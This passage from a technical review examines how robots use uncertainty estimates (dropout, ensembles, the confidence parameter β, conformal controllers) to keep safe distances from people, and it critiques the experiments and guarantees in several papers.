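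The second condition for useful caution is that the cautious action must be safer. The objection shows that slowing down can fail this condition, but not that it usually does. Near pedestrians at walking pace, a slower robot generally gives itself and the pedestrians more time to react, and hits less hard if they collide. Lütjens and colleagues didn't test the objection. Their simulation had no highway or adversarial agent, and they didn't compare their robot with a version that slowed down.

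Steering can also fail to meet the same condition. It needs a heading that is both safe and less uncertain, and a crowded corridor may not have one. In *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025), a planner had to guide a simulated robot past several people recorded on camera in a narrow corridor. For about a second it found no feasible path and moved the robot backwards, and the robot later passed one person with 18 centimetres to spare. The robot of Lütjens and colleagues can choose only its heading, from 11 options. If all of them are uncertain, it takes the least bad one without slowing down, so steering would work better with slowing as a second option.

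Lütjens and colleagues also object to switching to a fallback controller, because an abrupt change can make a vehicle uncomfortable to ride in and hard to predict. They want the robot to turn away early enough that a separate safety controller rarely has to take over.

### A penalty that starts as a reward

During training, λ_v rises linearly from −50,000 to 200, so it is negative for more than 99 percent of the rise. While it is negative, disagreement among the robot's networks lowers the cost of a heading, so the robot seeks out the situations on which they disagree most. At −50,000, a variance of 0.001 lowers the cost by 50, twice what a collision predicted with certainty adds.

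A robot that avoids uncertainty from the start rarely tries anything new, and averaging 100 predictions makes its choices even less varied. The untrained networks also give useless collision estimates, so the time term makes the robot head straight for the goal even when an obstacle is in the way. Lütjens and colleagues compared a constant λ_v with a rising one by placing a stationary obstacle in the robot's path. When the obstacle was close to the start, the robot with a constant λ_v got stuck with a policy that crashed in 80 percent of runs, while the rising weight led to a better policy. When the obstacle was farther away, both versions learned to avoid nearly all collisions.

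The schedule reverses the order of the 2017 experiments, which began cautiously, and deals with the lack of exploration that may have held back the cautious drone. But it depends on crashes being harmless, as they are in simulation.

### Four faults missing from the training data

Lütjens and colleagues trained the robot with one simulated pedestrian who helped to avoid collisions. They then introduced four faults absent from training. They added random errors to the pedestrian's position and velocity, with standard deviations of 0.5 m and 0.5 m/s. They dropped a fifth of the observations at random. They hid the pedestrian's position in a third test and the velocity in a fourth. The baseline was a robot trained with λ_v set to zero.

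| Condition | Variance, summed over the 11 headings | Collisions compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.363 | Similar |
| Added noise | 0.820 | Fewer |
| Velocity hidden | 1.37 | Fewer |
| Observations dropped | 1.93 | Similar |
| Position hidden | 2.41 | Fewer |

A set of probabilities can't have a variance much above 0.25, so the sum over 11 headings can hardly exceed 2.75. With the position hidden, the networks therefore disagreed almost as much as possible, with many predictions near 0 and many near 1. All four faults were clearly detectable from the uncertainty.

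A larger rise in uncertainty did not reliably mean fewer collisions. Dropped observations produced the second-highest variance but no reduction in collisions, although the baseline took longer to reach the goal. Added noise produced the smallest rise but came with fewer collisions. Variance can help a robot steer only if it differs between headings, and the totals don't show whether it did. In a simpler test, Lütjens and colleagues trained a network only on obstacles to the robot's right. When an obstacle appeared on the left, uncertainty rose mainly for headings towards it, which is the kind of difference a robot can use to steer.

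The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the baseline also trained without the early reward for uncertainty, so it probably collected a narrower range of experience. Some of its extra collisions may come from this poorer training rather than the missing penalty. Second, no version of the robot kept a larger fixed distance from every pedestrian. Unlike a constant penalty, a larger fixed distance would have changed the robot's path, and it might have prevented as many collisions as the uncertainty penalty did.

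### Pedestrians who did not give way

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* opens with an illustration of the case that motivated the work, an uncooperative pedestrian on a personal vehicle, unlike anyone in the training data. When Lütjens and colleagues tested their robot on pedestrians who made no effort to avoid it, the uncertainty did not rise significantly, so the penalty on uncertainty did not make the robot take extra care around the people who most required it.

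This does not meet the first condition, that uncertainty must rise before the failure happens. Lütjens and colleagues suggest that dropout may understate uncertainty on new inputs, or that the uncooperative pedestrians may not have been new to the networks, since cooperative pedestrians also walk in a straight line while far away.

### Was dropout to blame?

Several comparisons support the first explanation. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested software agents in a mirrored version of the environment they had trained in. Ensembles trained on resampled data gave higher uncertainty in the mirrored version throughout training, but dropout did so only some of the time. In a follow-up, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), dropout's uncertainty at one point fell sharply as the agent's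 performance got worse. One suggested reason is that the reduced networks dropout produces are too similar. *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025) found that simulated walking robots also learned more efficiently with an ensemble of ten than with dropout, likely because dropout is overconfident on unseen data.

Flögel and colleagues got the opposite result in 2024. They trained a navigation policy in scenes with one other person, using proximal policy optimisation, a common trial-and-error learning method. The policy outputs a speed and a change of heading, and they measured its uncertainty as the spread of those outputs across 20 dropout samples or an ensemble of 20 separately trained networks. Each additional person raised dropout's estimate of epistemic uncertainty in the heading by about twice its undisturbed value, and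 the ensemble's by 0.8 times. With noisy observations, the figures were 2.0 and 0.18. In noisy scenes, the responses that dropout triggered prevented all the collisions, while those that the ensemble triggered prevented 79 percent.

The ensemble's epistemic estimate was high in all conditions, which left it little room to rise. This is possibly because policies trained separately by trial and error can learn different habits that work equally well, such as passing people on the left or on the right. Their disagreement would then partly reflect those habits rather than a lack of data. For dropout, Flögel and colleagues switched off 10 percent of units during training but 50 percent when measuring uncertainty, and found that the 50 percent rate was crucial.

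Their robot became more cautious only if the uncertainty was above a threshold, a person was close, and the robot was not already moving away. In some conditions, the uncertainty estimated by dropout was higher one step before a collision than at the closest point of a safe encounter, so it did give a warning, but late. The robot was compared with one that never used the cautious controller. A comparison with one that always used it would have shown whether the uncertainty estimate was needed.

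The choice of uncertainty score may matter less than how readily the robot defers to a safer behaviour. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle, 2026) compared seven scores, including dropout and a three-network ensemble, for a classifier that recognises human activities. On first-person video, each of the other six scores led to the same decision to act or defer as the simplest one in at least 97.8 percent of cases. In a small simulation, letting the robot act more often raised the collision rate from 7 to 35 percent, while changing the score made little difference. Having the robot drive straight ahead when it deferred, instead of waiting safely, also caused many more collisions.

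When Gaus and colleagues left a fifth of the activities out of the video training data, the classifier was more confident about the unseen activities than the known ones, averaging 74 percent compared with 66 percent. The unseen activities probably resembled known ones closely enough for the classifier to assign them to the nearest known category. Better statistics may not solve this. McAllister and colleagues argue that a method like dropout or an ensemble estimates which networks fit the training data, and that even a perfect estimate would not show whether those networks can make sense of a different kind of input, such as country roads for a vision system trained in cities.

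### Tests on robots in 2026

Disagreement among the models in an ensemble can help a robot detect unusual inputs. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a language model plans a robot's tasks and sometimes proposes impossible ones, such as picking up the table. An ensemble rates each proposal. The variance of its ratings was about ten times larger for impossible proposals than for inputs from the training data, so the researchers could set thresholds that caught them without rejecting ordinary proposals.

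The closest successor to the steering robot is a four-legged one. In *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion*, Singh, Aluckal and colleagues (2026) trained three networks on flat ground to predict where the robot's feet will land, and drew 20 dropout samples from each. The planner's map assigns a higher cost to places where the predictions disagree, and the planner searches for a route around them. The uncertainty estimate depends on the commanded speed as well as the terrain, so the same ground can be familiar at one speed and unfamiliar at another. Training also rewards the networks for giving higher uncertainty where their errors are larger, so the method doesn't rely on disagreement arising by itself.

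In ten simulated runs, the gap between the robot's predicted and actual stability was 37 percent smaller on average than with a planner that only avoided tall obstacles. Without one run in which that planner did extremely badly, the reduction is about 22 percent. A planner that avoided rough ground regardless of uncertainty did better than the uncertainty-based system in two of the ten runs. A smaller stability error also doesn't necessarily mean fewer falls. Singh and colleagues then ran the system on a real Unitree Go1, where its map showed a higher penalty near a 2-centimetre ramp that both simpler planners missed.

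On robot arms, most recent tests use the uncertainty estimate to detect failures or switch controllers. In *SAFE-CHEM*, Jones, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) trained 15 networks for laboratory tasks such as lifting a vial, each on a random quarter of the demonstrations. If the networks' outputs vary much more than they did in successful runs, a rule-based controller takes over. In simulation, this system had a higher success rate and fewer safety violations than a single network, and it also worked on a real arm. Part of the gain may come from averaging the networks' actions and from having a reliable backup. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) measured disagreement in small ensembles of large general-purpose robot policies. Their measure was 8 percentage points more accurate at detecting failures than existing methods.

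A second large policy takes a lot of compute to train and run, and its predictions may be much like the first one's. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, instead measure directly how unfamiliar a scene is, by comparing the policy's internal representation of the scene with its representations of the training demonstrations. Their score is near 0 close to the demonstrations and near 1 far from them. In simulated household tasks, the score ranked tasks by failure rate about as well as a two-policy ensemble did, and was up to 50 times faster to compute.

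### Familiar scenes that behave differently

The second possible cause of the failure with uncooperative pedestrians is harder to fix. The pedestrians' positions and velocities were ordinary, and only their response to the robot was new. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) studied this kind of change in a simulated task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block. (This Khan is not the Kahn of the 2017 experiments.) Three networks predict what will happen next from image features that a separate, fixed network extracts.

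When the floor became slippery partway through a run, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its normal size, but the networks' disagreement fell to 0.77 times its normal level. An alarm set to go off in 5 percent of normal runs went off in only 2 percent of slippery ones. A change in lighting, which had no effect on how the block moved, raised disagreement to 1.13 times normal, the largest rise in the set. A robot that scaled its caution by this signal would have been less cautious on the slippery floor and more cautious when the lighting changed.

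Khan and Šiljak explain this with a standard distinction in statistics between covariate shift, where the inputs change, such as when the lighting changes, and concept shift, where the inputs look the same but lead to different outcomes, as on the slippery floor. Ensemble disagreement mainly reflects how rare an input was in training, so it can miss concept shift entirely. By the same reasoning, measuring a scene's distance from the training data would miss a change in friction that leaves the image unchanged.

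Adding more networks would probably not have helped, because the existing ones did not use the block's motion. Each received three successive frames, from which the way the block was sliding could be inferred. When Khan and Šiljak replaced the earlier frames with copies of the latest one, removing all signs of motion, the predictions stayed about as accurate, even on the slippery floor. The training data had only one level of friction, so the networks did not need to learn to recognise others. The pedestrian-avoiding robot may have had the same problem, since every pedestrian it trained with cooperated. The three networks had much less training than the published model they were based on, but that model did not use the block's motion either.

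Disagreement also becomes less informative as predictions extend further ahead, which matters for a controller that compares whole sequences of actions. In familiar conditions, the rank correlation between disagreement and error (1 if both rank cases in the same order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated) was 0.56 one step ahead and 0.22 by the fifteenth step. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 in situations like those in the training task, but no clear relationship when the actions were random. In the models studied in *Biased Dreams* (2026), long predictions tend to drift towards familiar states, so disagreement can shrink while the prediction moves further from reality. Khan and Šiljak did not see this shrinkage in their own model.

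One remedy is for the robot to infer how the world is behaving from its recent experience. *GRAM* (2024) describes a four-legged robot with a single policy that adapts to dynamics like those in training and uses an uncertainty estimate to behave more robustly under unfamiliar ones. A simpler option is to measure the error between each prediction and what happens next. On the slippery floor, this error doubled while disagreement fell. The robot can measure it only after acting, but it does rise when a familiar-looking floor, or perhaps a person, behaves unexpectedly.

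## A drone that gives more room to a person who behaves unexpectedly

Prediction errors revealed the slippery floor in Khan and Šiljak's work, and they can also reveal that a person is behaving unexpectedly. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses them to steer a small drone around a person walking in the same room. The drone has one simple model of where the person is heading, rather than an ensemble, and each time the person moves, it updates an estimate of how well that model fits. If the person swerves around spilled coffee that is missing from the drone's map, the estimate drops and the drone leaves more room.

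### A probability for every step

In the drone's model, the person is walking to a known goal. Each possible step has a cost, which is the length of the step plus the distance that would then remain. The model gives a step u the probability

P(u) = exp(−β·cost(u)) / Σ exp(−β·cost(u′)),

where the sum covers every step the person could take. Costly steps are less likely, and β determines how much less. Suppose the person is 5 metres from the goal. A half-metre step sideways costs about half a metre more than a half-metre step forwards. With β at 10, the step forwards is about 190 times as likely as the step sideways. With β at 0.05, the two are almost equally likely.

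Researchers usually call β the rationality coefficient, because a person with a β of zero would move at random and one with a very high β would always take the most efficient step. Fisac and colleagues call it "model confidence" instead, because the model can be wrong about a person who is behaving sensibly, such as someone walking around a puddle of coffee that the model doesn't include.

### What one turn does to the prediction

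β is unknown, so the drone keeps a probability for each of several possible values. After each movement the person makes, the drone applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each value by how likely the movement was under that value, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose going straight has a penalty of 0, turning aside has a penalty of 3, and β is either 2 or 0.1. The drone starts out 90 percent sure that β is 2, and then the person turns aside.

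| | β = 2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the turn | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Chance of a turn under this value | 0.0025 | 0.43 |
| Belief multiplied by chance | 0.0022 | 0.043 |
| Belief after the turn | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The predicted chance of another turn rises from about 4 percent to about 40 percent. To predict positions further ahead, the drone applies the step formula repeatedly for each value of β and averages the results, weighted by the probability it assigns to each value. Its planner rejects any position where the chance of a collision exceeds 1 percent. Suppose, in the example, that the person could reach a spot only by turning aside at every step. Before the unexpected turn, the chance that the person goes there is 1.8 percent if the spot is two steps away and 0.8 percent if it is three, so the planner avoids only the nearer one. After the unexpected turn, it avoids such spots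 up to five steps away.

The drone's caution returns to normal more slowly than it rises. The turn multiplied the odds of the low β by about 170, but each straight step afterwards cuts them by only about 40 percent, so the person would have to take ten straight steps to bring the drone's belief back to where it started. *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) presents a later version of the method. This version allows for a small chance at each step that β has changed, so old observations gradually lose their influence, as Bajcsy (2022) explains in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*.

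### What the safety guarantee covers

A drone never follows its planned path exactly, because of wind and the planner's simplified model of flight. The method therefore includes a tracking-error bound, a box around each planned position that the drone will not leave. *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues, 2018) describes how to calculate this bound as a pursuit game in which the drone chases the planned position. The calculation assumes that the planned position moves in whatever way is hardest to follow and that the wind, up to a set strength, pushes in the worst direction. The box must be large enough for the greatest distance that can then open between the drone and its planned position.

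The planner adds the width of this box to a 30-centimetre zone around the person. If the box were 20 centimetres wide, the planner would reject a position whenever the person had more than a 1 percent chance of being in the half-metre square around it. Fisac and colleagues show that the chance of a collision at any single moment is no higher than the predicted chance that the person is in that square. This limit allows for the drone's worst-case flying errors, but it holds only if the predicted probabilities of the person's behaviour are right.

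The guarantee is weaker for a whole flight. If a path has ten moments with a 1 percent risk each, the chance of at least one collision is between 1 and 10 percent, depending on how the risks overlap. The planner uses only the largest single risk, so it would estimate the total risk at 1 percent. Fisac and colleagues accept that this will "err on the side of optimism" and rely on frequent replanning to correct it. They had promised collision-free paths with arbitrarily high probability, but Fridovich-Keil and colleagues claim this only "to a good approximation". Bajcsy's thesis adds that having a safe plan now doesn't guarantee that the drone will find another later.

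A stronger guarantee would require the drone to avoid every place the person could reach, which would be hard in a test room only 3.66 metres square. A person walking at 1 m/s can get from the centre to any corner in 2.6 seconds. At its maximum planned speed of 0.25 m/s in each direction, the drone moves only about 65 centimetres along each axis in that time. In *Practical Algorithms for Reliable Autonomy*, Fridovich-Keil (2020) makes the same point about roads, where a car can hardly avoid a driver who wants to hit it.

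### Recorded walks and real flights

Fisac and colleagues used motion capture to record 48 walks by 16 people, then replayed the walks in a simulation with a drone. They compared the adaptive drone with two whose β was fixed. One had a β of 10, so it always relied on the model, and the other had a β of 0.05, so it hardly relied on it. They measured each drone's smallest distance from the person and the time it took to reach its goal.

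| Walk | Smallest distance with adaptive β | Travel time with adaptive β |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to a known goal | Similar to both fixed settings | Similar to both |
| Around a spill missing from the drone's model | Larger than with either | Shorter than with either |
| To two known goals, then an unknown one | Similar to both | Several seconds shorter than with either |

The drone with β fixed at 0.05 is a constant-caution baseline, and the adaptive drone did at least as well on both measures in all three settings. But Fisac and colleagues tested only two fixed values, at opposite extremes. A moderate value such as 1 might have been harder to beat, as might a moderate constant in the 2017 drone experiments.

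Surprisingly, the drone that trusted its predictions least passed closer to people at the spill than the adaptive one did, perhaps partly because of the 1 percent threshold. Suppose a prediction is spread evenly over everywhere a person walking at 1 m/s could reach. A half-metre square then contains 8 percent of the probability after one second, but only 0.9 percent after three. That is below the threshold, so the planner would treat every position three seconds ahead as safe, including one directly in the person's path. In Bajcsy's analysis too, the share of the reachable area that exceeds the threshold shrinks as the prediction goes further ahead. A very uncertain prediction can therefore make a planner less careful, unless the threshold is lower or the drone replans often enough to detect the danger at close range.

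The researchers also flew a real drone, a palm-sized Crazyflie 2.0, near a person who turned to avoid a spill. With adaptive β, the drone made a small correction and passed safely. With β fixed at 20, it kept predicting that the person would walk straight on, and Bajcsy's thesis describes the outcome both as a collision and as a near-collision. These flights show that the method works on a real drone, but there were too few to estimate a collision rate.

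Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues later flew two drones around two people. Their model treated the people as independent, so it couldn't predict that they would step around each other. When the people did so, the predictions spread out and one drone waited. Once the people had passed and the predictions had narrowed again, both drones finished their routes. Pagliarani and colleagues want trials to check that a robot's caution ends in this way when the reason for it has gone.

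### Learning too late

The drone becomes more careful only after the person has done something unexpected. This is soon enough if the person is several metres away, but too late if their first unexpected step takes them into the drone.

*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) describes a test scene in which a robot car was approaching an intersection at 21 m/s with the right of way when another driver pulled out early. A neural network called Trajectron++ had predicted that the driver would wait, because the surrounding cars were waiting. When the robot car kept a running estimate of confidence in the network, it detected a possible collision 47.8 metres from the stop line, which left it enough time to respond. Without that estimate, it detected the danger 5.83 metres from the line, a distance it would cover in less than 0.3 seconds at that speed, and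 it crashed despite braking as hard as it could.

A robot can also calculate in advance how long learning will take. Bajcsy's thesis does this for a simulated bookshop in which a person may be walking to a goal that isn't in the robot's model. Even if the person moved in the most revealing way, the robot would need between 0.9 and 2.7 seconds, depending on where the person started, to discover that its model didn't include the goal. At 1 m/s, the person could walk 2.7 metres before the robot had reason to become more careful.

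One answer is to be careful first and relax later. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) simulated a robot car turning left across the path of an oncoming car that might go straight or turn. The robot car guards against both possibilities at first, then commits to a plan for the more likely one. The table gives average results when the robot car's initial belief about the other driver was wrong. A negative distance means the cars overlapped.

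| When the robot car commits | Smallest distance between the cars | Distance still left to its goal |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.73 m | 6.88 m |
| After 0.33 seconds | −1.55 m | 5.13 m |
| After the longest time learning could take | 0.54 m | 5.25 m |

Committing after 0.33 seconds led to collisions because the car hadn't yet seen enough of the other driver's behaviour. Waiting for the calculated time avoided collisions and still brought the car closer to its goal than guarding against both possibilities throughout. The gain was larger when the initial belief was right. In that case, the car ended 2.33 metres from its goal and came no closer than 0.58 metres to the other car.

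### Nowhere left to go

As predictions spread, they can fill all the space a robot might use. Researchers call this the freezing robot problem. According to *Frozone* (2020), a frozen robot either stops completely or moves back and forth without getting anywhere.

Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, tested a much faster version of the β method on a wheeled robot in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room with up to five people. It follows 8,192 simulated copies of each person on a graphics processor and makes about 125 predictions a second for one person. Speed matters because a person walking at 1.42 m/s and a robot approaching at 1 m/s get 24 centimetres closer every tenth of a second. But with several people in the room, the predictions covered most of the free space and the robot became too cautious.

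To fix this, Lu and colleagues ruled out fast movements for anyone the camera detected standing still. This frees space but removes the robot's margin for someone who suddenly sets off. Their planner penalised positions with a collision probability of 10 percent or more, a much looser limit than the drone's 1 percent. When one version of the planner couldn't find a clear path, the robot continued along its previous one, which avoids freezing but may lead through an area that is dangerous according to the latest predictions. The robot averaged 0.7 m/s with this planner. Lu and colleagues saw some near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and what people did. They didn't compare the robot with one whose confidence was fixed, so we can't tell from their tests whether the β updates made it safer.

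*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports an argument that a robot that doesn't model cooperation can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone will go. In a dense crowd, there may be no gap until the robot moves forward and people make room for it. The drone's model leaves out this cooperation because it assumes that the person ignores the drone.

Later work described in Bajcsy's thesis also accounts for how the other person reacts to the robot. A robot car merging into a roundabout estimates whether a human driver is likely to make room, and guards only against actions that are plausible under its model of the driver. If the driver stops behaving as the model predicts, the car goes back to guarding against everything the driver could do. In simulation, a car that always guarded against everything aborted its merge even though the other driver was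 cooperating. A car that relied on the model without checking it against the driver's behavior crashed when the driver didn't cooperate.

### One number for every kind of error

A low β indicates that the model fits the person's behaviour badly, but not why. The person may be avoiding a spill, heading for a goal unknown to the model or pacing during a phone call. Anyone watching could easily predict the path of someone walking steadily towards a door the model doesn't know about. The drone only spreads out its prediction and leaves more room, without getting better at predicting where the person will go.

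Fisac and colleagues suggest estimating the person's goal together with β, which works if the true goal is among those the robot considers. They also propose re-estimating the rest of the model when β falls. Other robots use past errors to adjust their distance, without modeling the person or identifying what caused the errors.

Another method in Bajcsy's thesis uses the model only to rule out very unlikely actions by the person, then guards against all the others equally. In simulations where the model assumed the wrong goal for the person, the usual Bayesian predictions led the robot into unsafe paths, while this method kept it safer. A robot that guarded against every possible action had to leave the area.

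## Robots that adjust their distance from people by past errors

After each step, a robot can check how close it came to someone, or how far off its last prediction was, and become slightly more or less careful. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) controls a planner's caution with a single number, which it adjusts in this way. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a learned policy a range of likely error around each prediction and penalises the policy during training for entering those ranges.

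### One number for caution

Lekeufack and colleagues call the number λ. In their general theory, a large λ makes the robot bold and a small one makes it cautious. Each step t brings a loss between 0 and 1, where 0 might mean that the robot kept its distance and 1 that it came far too close. The engineer chooses a target ε for the average loss and a learning rate η, and the controller calculates

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(ε − loss).

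If the target loss ε is 0.05, a full loss lowers λ by 0.95η and a step without loss raises it by 0.05η, so 19 steps without loss cancel one full loss. While losses average less than the target, λ keeps rising and the robot becomes less cautious until losses return. The controller therefore doesn't bring losses down to zero. This makes coming too close to a person a better choice of loss than a collision, because it is tolerable now and then.

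### Why the average loss stays near the target

Lekeufack and colleagues prove that the average loss ends up close to the target or below it, however people move and however bad the predictions are. They assume only that there is some value λ_safe such that, if λ stays at or below it for K steps in a row, the average loss over those steps is at most ε. The K steps allow for the time a moving robot needs to get clear of people.

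The proof starts by adding up all the changes to λ. After t steps, λ has moved from its first value λ₁ by η times the difference between tε and the total loss. Rearranging this gives

average loss = ε + (λ₁ − λ(t+1)) / (ηt).

The average can therefore exceed the target only if λ has fallen, and the rest of the proof shows that λ can't fall far. A single step lowers it by at most η. To drop below λ_safe − Kη, it would first have to spend K steps below λ_safe. But the average loss over those K steps is at most ε, so λ would end them no lower than it began. It would already have been below λ_safe − Kη at the start of the K steps, so there can be no first time that it crosses that line. Putting this lowest possible value into the formula gives the bound:

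average loss ≤ ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K) / t.

If (λ₁ − λ_safe)/η is 20 and K is 10, the average loss over 1,000 steps exceeds the target by at most 30/1,000, or 0.03, so with a target of 0.05 the average loss is at most 0.08. Over the first 100 steps, the excess could be as high as 0.30, and over the first 30 steps the bound doesn't exclude any possible average loss.

The losses can also come one after another. After 400 steps without a loss, λ would be 20η higher than before, and it would take about 21 full losses in a row to bring it back down. The average loss over all 421 steps would still be 5 percent.

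### Crossing a campus square

The main test used a video from the Stanford Drone Dataset, which contains aerial recordings of people on the Stanford campus. A simulated robot had to cross a busy square among the recorded pedestrians, who could not react to it. Its planner minimised the distance to the goal minus λ times the distance to the nearest predicted person. If λ were 0.5, the robot would accept a position one metre farther from the goal only if it was also more than two metres farther from the nearest predicted person.

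The sign of λ flips in this experiment, so a larger λ makes the robot more cautious. In effect, λ rises when the nearest person is less than 2 metres away and falls when everyone is farther away.

Lekeufack and colleagues compared the controller with three other planners. One ignored people (λ = 0) and one was always cautious (λ = 1). The third drew a region around each predicted position, widened the regions after wrong predictions, narrowed them after correct ones, and tried to stay outside all of them.

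| Planner | Learning rate | Time to goal | Smallest distance to a person | Average distance to the nearest person | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | none | 8.6 s | 0.16 m | 4.1 m | Yes |
| Avoids regions | 0.01 | 26.7 s | 0.80 m | 4.6 m | Yes |
| Avoids regions | 0.1 | 24.7 s | 0.79 m | 4.8 m | Yes |
| Conformal controller | 50 | 20.0 s | 0.61 m | 3.3 m | Yes |
| Conformal controller | 100 | 17.4 s | 1.14 m | 3.8 m | No |
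| Conformal controller | 500 | 17.3 s | 1.12 m | 4.0 m | No |
| Conformal controller | 1,000 | 16.2 s | 1.27 m | 3.6 m | No |
| Always cautious | none | Never arrived | 2.27 m | 6.3 m | No |

With a learning rate of 50, the controller adjusted λ too slowly to keep up with the people nearby, and the robot collided. At the three higher rates, the robot crossed safely and took about 7 to 10 seconds less than with the planner that avoided regions.

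Lekeufack and colleagues attribute the difference in speed to their controller ignoring uncertainty that doesn't affect the decision. At one point, the other planner made a wrong prediction about someone far from the robot, and its regions grew and blocked the robot's way, although that person was not going to cross the robot's path. The conformal controller doesn't react to such an error, because λ changes only with the robot's actual distance from people. However, the same λ applies to everyone, so after a close pass with one person, the robot keeps farther away from all the others too, including those whose movements it predicted correctly.

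There is little evidence for the controller's advantage. Every result comes from the same video, start and goal. The test also included only extreme constant values of λ, as the drone experiments did with β. A robot with a constant λ of 0.3, for example, might have crossed the square just as safely.

### What an average can hide

The controller is meant to keep the average distance to the nearest person above 2 metres. Every planner in the table met this target, including the one that ignored people and passed within 16 centimetres of someone. A run with nine steps at 4 metres and one at zero averages 3.6 metres, so it would meet the target despite a collision. If the loss instead counted the steps on which someone was closer than a metre, large distances on other steps would not offset a close pass as easily.

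*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) calls average guarantees "dangerously misleading" where safety is critical, because safer decisions can offset a dangerous one in the average. For example, a medical policy that is safe on average over all patients may not be safe for those it sends to surgery.

There may also be no safe setting. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024), which applies the same kind of controller to several agents, has to assume that sufficiently cautious decisions are available. In the campus video, the robot stopped when the regions left it no path, but pedestrians sometimes walked into it even while it stood still.

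The controller also learns only from losses that have already occurred. Lekeufack and colleagues describe an alternative for engineers who can test the robot beforehand. The engineers try many settings on the same test cases and choose the least cautious one whose average loss is low enough. For a target of 5 percent and 100 test cases, the average must be at most 4.05 percent, which leaves a small allowance for chance. The method assumes that real situations resemble the test cases and that a more cautious setting never increases the loss. It builds on conformal risk control, which *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) applies to a robot among several people.

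### Setting the speed of a conveyor belt

Some failures are acceptable in a factory, so the robot can learn from them. Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot that picks items off a conveyor belt, where λ is the belt's speed on a scale from 0 to 1. A faster belt brings more items, but the robot drops a larger share of them. The loss was the share of failed grasps, and the target was 5 percent.

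In the simulation, a robot moving at speed λ attempts about 10√λ grasps per step, and each fails with probability 0.2λ. At full speed, it attempts about ten grasps and drops about two. At a speed of 0.25, it attempts about five and fails 5 percent of the time, which is the target. The controller isn't given these formulas and adjusts the speed using only the observed failure rate. If one grasp in five fails, it lowers the speed by 0.15η, and if none fail, it raises the speed by 0.05η.

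Over 1,000 runs of 2,000 steps each, the controller did as well as a system that was given the right speed from the start. Two standard trial-and-error algorithms went over the 5 percent limit. Conditions never changed during a run, so the best choice was a constant speed, which the controller found. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that varying the speed from moment to moment prevents failures, though an engineer could use the same method to choose a fair constant-caution baseline.

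### Error ranges around predicted people

The regions that blocked the robot on the campus square came from adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which Gibbs and Candès introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). ACI extends conformal prediction, which uses past errors to estimate a range for the next one. If 90 of the last 100 predictions were within 40 centimetres of the person's true position, a circle of that radius around the next prediction should contain the person about 90 percent of the time. This works only if the next error comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones, which may not be true when the crowd changes.

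ACI widens the range after each miss and narrows it after each hit. The proof resembles the one for λ, but here a safe setting always exists, because an infinitely large range can't miss. Such a range is of little practical use, though, because the robot has no path left if a person could be anywhere.

The guarantee is again only an average. With a target of 10 percent misses and the settings that Gibbs and Candès used, the miss rate over T predictions can differ from the target by up to 181/T, so after 1,000 predictions it could still be 28 percent. For that reason, *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the ordinary one. Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on share prices, including those of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They checked that about 90 percent of values fell within the range over periods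 of two years, whereas a robot may cross a square in less than half a minute.

A high learning rate helps the range adapt quickly but makes it swing between too wide and too narrow. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), by the same two statisticians, describes a variant that runs several learning rates side by side and favours those that have recently worked best. Yao and colleagues used this variant, with rates of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 and a target of 10 percent misses. With a rate of 0.1, the radius of the circle around a predicted position grows by 9 centimetres after a miss and shrinks by 1 centimetre after a hit.

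### Policies that take uncertainty as an input

The planners on the campus square compared possible paths at every step, but a policy trained by trial and error outputs a movement directly, so it has to learn how to respond to an error range. In *Learning Resilient Behaviors for Navigation Under Uncertainty*, Fan, Long and colleagues (2019) trained an early policy of this kind. One network predicts the robot's next laser scan and gives an uncertainty for each point. The policy receives these uncertainties, which also determine how random its movements are in training. Because the robot can't steer precisely near an uncertain obstacle, it learns to leave more room to avoid hitting it. Late in training, a penalty on randomness also teaches it to avoid uncertain areas.

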